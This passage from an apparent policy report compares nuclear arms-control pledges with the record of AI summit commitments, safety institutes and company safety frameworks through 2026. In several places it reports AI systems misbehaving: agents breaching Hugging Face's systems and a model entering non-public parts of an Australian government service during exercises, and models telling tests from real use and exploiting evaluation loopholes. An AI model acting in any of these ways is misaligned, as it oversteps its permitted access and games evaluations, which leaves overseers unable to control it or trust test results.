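Bush's advisers had prepared the plan in about three weeks, because a failed coup in Moscow that August had made them worry about who would control Soviet warheads if the country fell apart. START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two presidents signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate. It did not enter into force until December 1994. Russia had collected the Soviet tactical weapons from the other republics by May 1992, and the Americans completed their withdrawals of tactical weapons that July.

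Few treaties have coincided with cuts as large as those in tactical nuclear warheads since 1991. Estimates of the Soviet stock that year range from about 12,000 to 22,000. Outside experts now estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 and the United States has about 200.

Nobody can say exactly how much of Russia's reduction the pledges account for, or whether Russia kept them all, because the two sides never exchanged inventories and could not inspect each other's storage sites. Russia reported that it had nearly finished the reductions. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said that it had not fully kept its promises on ground-launched weapons. The Russian foreign ministry objected to the word "obligations" and described the pledges as gestures of goodwill. The United States has continued to doubt that Russia finished, and has also moved away from its own pledges. In 2023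 Congress ordered the development of a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile.

Both governments also had their own reasons to give these weapons up. American nuclear shells in West Germany could reach only targets in Germany or neighbouring countries, and the Warsaw Pact, which they were there to stop, had dissolved. Small, scattered warheads are also the easiest kind to steal. Downs and his colleagues would say that the pledges were easy to keep, and they would be largely right. Still, the Soviet cuts came quickly after an American offer, when Moscow had many other problems to deal with, so the offer probably affected at least their timing.

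### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama invited the leaders of 46 other countries to Washington in April 2010 to discuss how to keep plutonium and highly enriched uranium away from terrorists. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Like the AI summits, they had no founding treaty or secretariat.

Each Nuclear Security Summit ended with a cautious consensus communiqué, but leaders were also expected to bring national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", which the other participants did not have to join. A reluctant government could therefore weaken the communiqué without stopping others from promising more.

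At the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit, 30 countries made 67 national pledges. Two years later, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American non-profits, judged that about 80% of them had been completed. The White House counted more than 260 pledges from the first three summits and said in 2016 that countries had carried out nearly three-quarters of them. Much of the evidence came from governments' own progress reports, and some pledges were easy to fulfill, such as holding a training course. Ukraine made a harder one in 2010, when it promised to get rid of all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit. It shipped out the last of it days before the leaders met in Seoul. In return, the United States had offered to build it a new research facility.

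The most durable gift basket dates from 2014. The Netherlands, South Korea and the United States persuaded 32 other countries to promise that their national rules would meet the aims of the International Atomic Energy Agency's security recommendations, and that they would periodically invite foreign experts to review their arrangements. Russia, China and India stayed out. Later that year, at the signatories' request, the agency issued the pledge as one of its information circulars, INFCIRC/869. This put the text on permanent record and let any member of the agency join, including those never invited to a summit, but did not make the pledge binding. China and India had both joined by 2016. By contrast, the Seoul commitments on AI have only a page on a British government website.

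Obama ended the Nuclear Security Summits on schedule in 2016, and Russia boycotted the last one. The summits left action plans for five international organisations and a contact group of officials. The International Atomic Energy Agency took over the high-level meetings, but ministers at its 2024 conference could not agree on a declaration, and the co-presidents issued their own statement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that rates how well countries protect nuclear materials, reported in 2020 that progress had slowed markedly since the summits, and in 2023 that conditions were getting worse in many places. Officials apparently worked harder when their head of government had to report to the others every two years.

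### Reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has 191 parties. It allows the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain to have nuclear weapons but obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other parties have promised never to acquire any. Every five years the parties hold a conference to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The political promises in a final document are generally not binding, unlike the treaty itself.

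In 2000 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. These included bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force early, concluding a treaty on fissile material for weapons within five years, and preserving the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between Washington and Moscow. The United States announced its withdrawal from the 1972 treaty in December 2001. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, and governments have never concluded the treaty on fissile material. At the 2005 review conference the American delegation would not reaffirm the steps, and the conference ended without agreement on a substantive text.

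The 2010 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because its president divided the final document in two. He presented the account of how states had behaved since 2000 on his own responsibility, in effect as a chair's summary, and asked for consensus only on what to do next. States agreed on a plan with 64 actions. They also promised a 2012 conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, but it did not take place, and a dispute over how to revive it prevented consensus at the 2015 review. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. A year later, at a preparatory meeting, objections led by Iran prevented the chair from issuing even his own summary as an official paper.

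The NPT parties again failed to adopt a final text in May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut his draft from 13 pages to eight over five versions. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet never put the text forward for adoption.

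The five nuclear powers had meanwhile worked together to remove specific promises about their own arsenals. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deleted promises included no first use of nuclear weapons and a successor to New START, the last American-Russian treaty on long-range weapons, which has expired. The parties also lost a draft provision, which few of them seem to have opposed, to set aside time at the next review for states to question the nuclear powers about their national reports. On the last day the American delegate proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process separately, but Russia and China blocked this.

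The treaty itself remains in force, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out. This is an advantage over AI declarations, which have no binding agreement to fall back on when a conference fails. But the treaty did not make its parties carry out their promises of 2000 and 2010. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) described support for the treaty as strong in rhetoric and weak in follow-through. The next review is in 2031.

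### Declarations on military AI

Diplomats who work on military AI have borrowed heavily from this tradition. In February 2023 the American government published a coalition statement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsers would review the legality of military AI, train its users, test it, and be able to switch off systems that behaved in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

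The Declaration resembled rules that the Pentagon already had, so endorsing it meant little change for the United States. It also left the United States free to change those rules. In June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues note, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and he did not need the other endorsers' consent.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, traces how support for the series grew and then fell. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague. More than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither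 the United States nor China endorsed "Pathways to Action", the text from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. These texts have no withdrawal procedure, and a government that changes its mind can decline to endorse the next one.

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. By July, the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 signatories, including three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan. The 20 principles they accepted demand little. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage governments to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". The drafters took up two of the five main recommendations from an expert commission linked to the summits. They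 left out a permanent forum and a network of experts, both of which would have cost money, and a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

That last idea has appeared in a series of documents since 2023, and governments have repeatedly dropped it.

| Document | Human control over nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| First version of the American Political Declaration, February 2023 | Included |
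| Final version, November 2023 | Omitted |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Included; China did not endorse the text |
| American and Chinese statements after Biden and Xi met in Lima, November 2024 | Both governments affirmed it |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI and nuclear weapons, 2025 | Every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Omitted |
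| Draft outcome of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review, May 2026 | In the first draft but not the last |

No government is known to want a computer to decide on nuclear war, so the principle of human control is unlikely to be the obstacle. Nuclear powers dislike accepting conditions on their arsenals from countries that have no nuclear weapons and can offer no restraint in exchange. China would not endorse the Seoul text, but two months later it affirmed the same principle alongside the United States, which accepted it too.

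### American and Chinese understandings

The United States and China each published their own account of the Lima understanding instead of a joint document, as they had in September 2015, when President Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets through hacking. The security company FireEye later reported that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by mid-2016. But the decline began a year before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it.

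The two governments again used separate statements for a channel to report AI incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two sides had agreed to set up the channel and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

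The two statements match closely but not completely. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as expecting the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as expecting it "in November 2026". The White House described a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement referred to "AI incidents". The White House also said that the two leaders had chosen the American term, so its absence from the Chinese text is rather odd. If the terms cover different systems, the two governments have no common text to settle which one applies.

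Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article mentions that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June. Washington might consider that too minor or too embarrassing to report to Beijing.

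Older arrangements were more exact. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice before test-firing a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The rule is specific enough for an official to tell whether it covers a launch. A telephone line alone is less useful. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between defence ministers.

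Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before they need the line in a crisis. Bessent has similar ambitions for the dialogue. He said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

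Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the promise is uncertain because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying it once to "any military decisions" and once only to "major" operations. The first version would rule out an air-defence system that fires by itself at incoming missiles, and the second probably would not. Xi called in Shenzhen for the technology to stay under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but his statement was much more general than either of Bessent's.

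### Reciprocity, verification and small numbers

Matching pledges worked in 1991 because each government was better off keeping its own pledge, whatever the other did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 3 units of safety from theft and accidents by destroying its old artillery shells, and loses 1 unit of military strength. It has a net gain of 2 units even if its rival cheats, and it gains another 4 if the rival destroys its shells too.

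Suppose a government gains 2 units of safety but loses 5 units of advantage by delaying its companies' frontier models for six months. Suppose it also gains 6 units if its rival delays too.

| | Rival delays | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Government delays** | 3 | −3 |
| **Government carries on** | 6 | 0 |

Both sides prefer a joint delay (3 each) to no delay (0 each). But each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so neither can rely on an unverified promise. A government that believes it is ahead may not see the gain from a joint delay. Rugaber and colleagues reported that, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump said of working with China on AI, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading".

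Verification is therefore more important for a promise to slow down than it was for the cuts of 1991. The lack of verification in 1991 also caused a problem later. When the American Senate approved New START in 2010, it asked the president to seek talks with Russia on tactical weapons. The talks never began, and the two governments still have no agreed count from which to start. Promises to inform are easier, since breaches partly come to light without formal verification. An early-warning satellite will detect a missile launch that nobody announced, and a serious AI incident that one government failed to report may well come out through its victims. Neither side loses its lead by sending an alert, either, which probably explains why Trump accepted a channel while resisting almost everything else.

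Small numbers helped with speed. Bush and Gorbachev exchanged major pledges in eight days, while the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on an eight-page document in four weeks. But the dispute that contributed most to that failure was between the United States and Iran, so a smaller meeting that included both might also have failed. Washington and Beijing also face a difficulty over frontier AI that the earlier presidents did not, because companies own the leading American models. Bush and Gorbachev could each order their armies to hand over nuclear shells, but without legal authority Trump could promise Xi a delay only if the companies' executives agreed.

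## What governments did after Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Governments left the first three AI summits with about ten promises specific enough to check. They have kept most of the promises to set up an organisation, though often under a new name. Within nine months, they dropped the most ambitious promise, which was to work out common limits for dangerous AI.

The last column of the table is a judgement, based on what governments and companies were already doing before each summit.

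| Promise | Due | Responsible | Status in December 2026 | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: countries "agreed to support" a shared report on the science of frontier AI | Before the next summit | Yoshua Bengio as chair, with a British secretariat | Kept; two full editions, the second without American support | Probably not, or only later at the UN |
| Bletchley: governments "recognise their increasing role" in having outsiders test frontier models before and after release | None | Each government, for developers in its own country | Partly kept; access still depends largely on developers | Partly; three developers had already promised Britain early access |
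| Bletchley: a new British institute will be ready "to assess the next generation of models" | 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Kept; now the AI Security Institute | Yes; a British taskforce had already started the work |
| Bletchley: governments will plan to "share the outcomes of these evaluations" with countries where a model will be deployed | None | Nobody named | Some joint British and American reports, but no known general system | Partly |
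| Seoul: "shared ambition to develop an international network" on AI safety science | None | Ten countries and the EU | Kept; ten members, new name | Probably, in a looser form |
| Seoul: identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals" | Before the Paris summit, February 2025 | 27 countries and the EU, jointly | Lapsed | No |
| Paris: a platform for AI in the public interest | None | Governments, foundations and companies | Founded as Current AI | Probably, on a smaller scale |
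| Paris: a coalition on AI's environmental footprint | None | France and two UN agencies | Founded, with no common target | Unclear |
| Paris: an observatory on AI's use of energy | None | International Energy Agency | Opened in April 2025 | Yes; the agency was already studying the subject |

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, 29 countries and the EU agreed to support a report summarising what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain had commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, would provide a secretariat and expected it to be published before the next summit.

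Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report just before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK government expected the final report by the end of that year, but it came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. A short update followed in October, meant to bridge the gap until the next full edition (AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). That edition appeared in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

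The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has more than 30 writers, many of them from universities and research institutes, and makes no policy recommendations. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on the draft, but the writers decide what to change. No government can therefore block a sentence, as it could in the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments approve line by line. The drawback is that no government has accepted the AI report's findings. In that respect the report resembles a chair's summary, and a disclaimer gives Bengio ultimate responsibility for it.

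The 2026 edition lists panel members from 29 countries. New Zealand had joined since Bletchley and China remained, but the United States was missing. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the edition. American researchers still took part, including some from Stanford, Princeton and MIT. The companies that reviewed the edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

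Governments kept the promise to produce a report, but there is much less evidence that it affected policy. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer takes a set precaution if its model reaches a set capability. Less than three weeks later, his government issued the New Delhi Declaration, which took up neither idea.

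Bengio, the report's chair, also co-chairs the UN's newer scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report in July 2026 ranged from economics to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). To avoid duplicating the panel's work, Bengio and his colleagues had dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition of their own report and concentrated on risks at the frontier.

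On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The brief allowed the panel to respond faster than it could have in an annual report. The panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

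Unlike the UN panel, which the General Assembly created, the older report still depends on one government's goodwill. The UK government (2025) said it would keep providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". A year later the secretariat was still at the British institute, with help from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The UN would be an obvious home, but governments there might want more control over the text, and the United States had voted against the panel's membership.

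### Testing models before release

Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI attended the testing session at Bletchley. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), everyone present recognised the importance of governments and developers testing the next generation of models together. This involved more companies but was less definite than the promise Sunak had announced five months earlier, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models.

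Even those three were slow to deliver. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Access improved later that year. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (discussed in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, from the American think tank Brookings). The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

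By the end of 2025, the British government had memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI that included commitments to work with its institute, UK AISI, and Google DeepMind had begun a research partnership with the institute. This group includes Cohere, which had not been at the testing session, but not Meta, Mistral AI or xAI, which had. In June 2026 South Korea became the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan, according to IANS's *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The South Korean institute and OpenAI will exchange technical information and develop safety assessment methods that take account of the Korean language and society. Such a partnership does not necessarily entitle an institute to see every new model.

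Britain could have made access compulsory. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) pointed out that it had not done so a year later.

The United States went further in 2026, under a president who had shown little interest in the earlier summits' safety work. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" so that its capabilities could be assessed, then released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models over concerns about their hacking abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). Those abilities explain the interventions much better than a British chair's statement from 2023. The statement may have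 helped indirectly, by encouraging governments to hire people who could test models.

Access to models has also become less informative. Bengio and his colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Even if a government receives every model on time, it could now learn less than its officials expected when they made the promise.

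The promise to share results has produced the least. Britain and the United States published reports on their joint tests, but governments such as Kenya's and Chile's still have to rely on whatever the testing countries and the developers choose to release.

### Two institutes under new names

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that Sunak had set up in mid-2023 with £100 million. He announced the institute a week before the summit. It would almost certainly have existed without Bletchley, although the summit gave it publicity and introduced it to the companies whose models it wanted to test.

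The institute has outlasted two changes of prime minister, including one change of party. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Much of its testing already covered those serious risks, so its work changed less than the new name might suggest.

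The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at Bletchley and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Its first budget was $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Britain had given its taskforce £100 million. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after President Trump took office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to improve the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards.

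Lutnick probably kept the US institute open because the government still wanted to know how AI models could affect national security, and the staff who could find out already worked there. Other governments still use the word "safety". South Korea has an AI Safety Institute, and Australia has since set one up.

### The network of institutes

In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They listed steps it "may" include, such as sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents, but set no date and named nobody to organise it.

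The American government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and became its first chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the statement of intent on AI safety science in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join the network separately from the EU.

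The members also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to a NIST (2024) fact sheet for the meeting. That total combines one-off grants with the first year of longer commitments, and over $4 million of it came from foundations and an industry-backed fund. USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, was to provide the largest single share, $3.8 million. The Trump administration had dismantled the agency by July 2025, so some of that money may never have reached researchers.

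The network's main joint work has been three testing exercises.

| Date | Models | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change results |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safety and cybersecurity in ten languages | Scoring is partly subjective, and translations are imperfect |
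| July 2025 | Several unnamed models working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks | Agents behaved less safely than chatbots had, and automated judges were unreliable |

The Korean AISI summarises the second exercise, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, which was the largest. Singapore led the part on leaks and fraud. The institutes tested two models as agents, giving them about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. Other AI models judged whether the agents behaved safely, and people who spoke each language checked the judgements. In their best languages, one agent passed 57% of the time and the other passed 35%. Chatbots had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise, but with different tasks and models. The two AI judges disagreed with the human checkers in 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient.

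In the cybersecurity part, which Britain led, two models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. An evaluator who missed those faults might have underestimated the models' abilities. This finding helps people who write tests, but it does not establish whether a new model is safe to release. The institutes had set out to test their methods, and the first two exercises used models that anybody could download.

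The list of participants in the third exercise includes every member except the United States. American officials attended the network's meeting that July, according to the Australian government, and CAISI hosted the next one, in San Diego in December. There the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

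The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American officials listed their aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". The administration had disowned much of its predecessor's AI policy, but it claimed this part by crediting CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name.

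At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network's members presented their first full guidance document (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). It is about automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers, and is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Ministers at the Seoul summit had planned to work together on guidelines for safety testing, and this result came a little over two years later. In November, the signatories of the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (Government.nl's title for the text that the Élysée published as a "call") recognised that the network could help to make test results comparable between countries. The guidance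 covers how to measure a model but does not specify what result should stop its release.

### The missing thresholds

 

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), ministers named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state groups in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

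A threshold needs a number, or at least a test with a clear pass and fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 out of 100 novices can complete the laboratory steps for a dangerous virus using only a search engine. Governments would have to decide whether a model that raises this to 10 gives meaningful assistance, or whether the threshold should be 30. They would also have to agree on who runs the trial and what happens to a model that crosses it.

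The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented the statement as a commitment by 27 nations to work together. The ministers' own wording was much weaker. They had a "plan to collaborate" and an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration", and nobody was in charge of drafting the proposals. China was not among the 27 (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024).

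The OECD consulted the public on risk thresholds in summer 2024, but the 27 governments do not appear to have published a joint proposal. The statement from the Paris summit praised the two earlier summits and did not mention thresholds. France had chosen other priorities. The United States had supported the work in Seoul, but it had a new president by the time of the Paris summit and did not sign the statement.

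The change of president cannot be the whole explanation, because the Biden administration was in office for eight of the nine months between the two summits and no proposal appeared in that time either. The task was technically difficult, and it could have required a government to tell one of its own leading companies to stop. Companies were also setting their own thresholds, which gave governments a reason to wait.

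The leaders who signed the September 2026 call revived the idea of thresholds but proposed none. In the Paris Declaration that November, governments and developers promised a common framework for managing risk, again without a shared limit.

### What the Paris summit set up

France wanted the 2025 summit to produce projects as well as a statement. The largest was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, such as open software and data in languages that commercial developers neglect. It started with $400 million in commitments from the French government, philanthropic foundations and companies including Google, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It later appointed as chief executive Ayah Bdeir, an engineer and entrepreneur who had worked at Mozilla.

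Current AI can continue without the next summit host because it has its own staff and donors. Its backers have until 2030 to reach the $2.5 billion target, and until then the best measure of progress is how much they have paid. Several of the foundations were already funding similar work, so part of the first $400 million would probably have gone to public-interest AI anyway.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, is a looser body. It began with about 90 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 countries. They agreed to work on ways to measure and reduce AI's environmental footprint, but the founders announced no common fund and no limit on energy, water or emissions, so a company could join and still build as many data centres as before. The coalition is most clearly useful for developing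 standard measurements, which any later limit would require.

The International Energy Agency opened its observatory on energy and AI in April 2025 and published a report alongside it. The agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption, and projected that their use would more than double by 2030. It had held a conference on the subject before the Paris summit and would almost certainly have published these figures without the summit.

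### Why some promises lasted

One explanation for this record is that a promise survives if it has an organisation, a budget and a named person in charge. At first sight, the cases support this explanation.

| Commitment | Organisation | Budget | Named lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report | British secretariat | Paid largely by Britain | Bengio | Lasted |
| British institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted, with a narrower remit |
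| American institute | Yes | Yes, but small | Yes | Lasted, with a different purpose |
| Network of institutes | No separate one | No common fund | American chair, then British coordinator | Lasted |
| Current AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted so far |
| Sharing test results with other countries | No | No | No | Little to show |
| Risk thresholds | No | No | No | Lapsed |

An organisation has employees who want to continue their work, and a new minister has to decide to close it, whereas a promise shared by 27 governments can lapse without any decision. This explanation applies to the network even though it has no common fund, because its members already employed the people who did the work.

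But governments may give staff and money to the promises they already intend to keep, in which case funding reflects commitment more than it explains why those promises lasted. The promises that lasted were also easier to keep, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. A report without recommendations does not oblige anyone to act, and an institute that tests models by invitation does not threaten any company's release date. Shared thresholds could have obliged companies or governments to act and delayed releases, and a secretariat might only have made the failure of those thresholds more visible.

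The American cases also show that a budget gives little protection. USAID had a large budget and a named administrator, and the new administration closed it anyway. CAISI survived, partly by becoming useful to a different policy. It would count as a success in a tally of organisations, but its stated purpose has changed somewhat from the one other governments welcomed at Bletchley.

Before the 2024 American election, Brookings warned that the process was fragile and depended heavily on who won. The technical work held up better than that warning suggested, but the political work on limits did not. This is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that governments kept the parts that required the least of them.

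It would be easier to tell these explanations apart if governments made a hard promise and had a competent organisation to carry it out. If governments at the 2027 Geneva summit gave the network of institutes money, a deadline and the job of drafting thresholds, they could no longer blame another failure on having no one to do the work. Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit and its possible outcomes, according to BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

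## How far AI companies have kept their pledges

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, according to the latest full counts. The companies' central promise was to stop work on a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Only six of the twelve frameworks covered every part of that promise at the end of 2025, and several leading developers have weakened it.

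### Who published a framework

The 16 original signatories had almost nine months to write a framework before the deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. The four later signatories signed three days before the deadline (MLex, 2025).

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies shortly after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. The thresholds were vague even in the frameworks of companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

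METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. That total looks better than the Midas result because METR only counted documents, while Midas also judged their contents. Meta had published a framework a week before the summit and xAI published a draft on the opening day, but Midas included both companies among the ten that fell short. xAI's draft covered only future models, and the company took just over six months to produce the final version it had promised within three.

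METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists each signatory in a table, which separates the companies that had a framework before the Seoul meeting from those that did not.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published a framework after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
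| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The number of signatories with a published framework was still twelve in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also reported that eight of the 20 had failed to publish one, but it relied on METR's list, so it is not a separate check. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, again counted twelve in early 2026. The most recent evidence, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers only seven of the signatories. The index assessed nine large developers on what they had disclosed by 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework.

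By then Mistral was almost sixteen months late with its framework. The company told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argued that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models. This is a fair objection to some of the grades, but it does not explain the missing framework. Mistral already published weights when it signed in Seoul, and Meta has written a framework that covers such releases.

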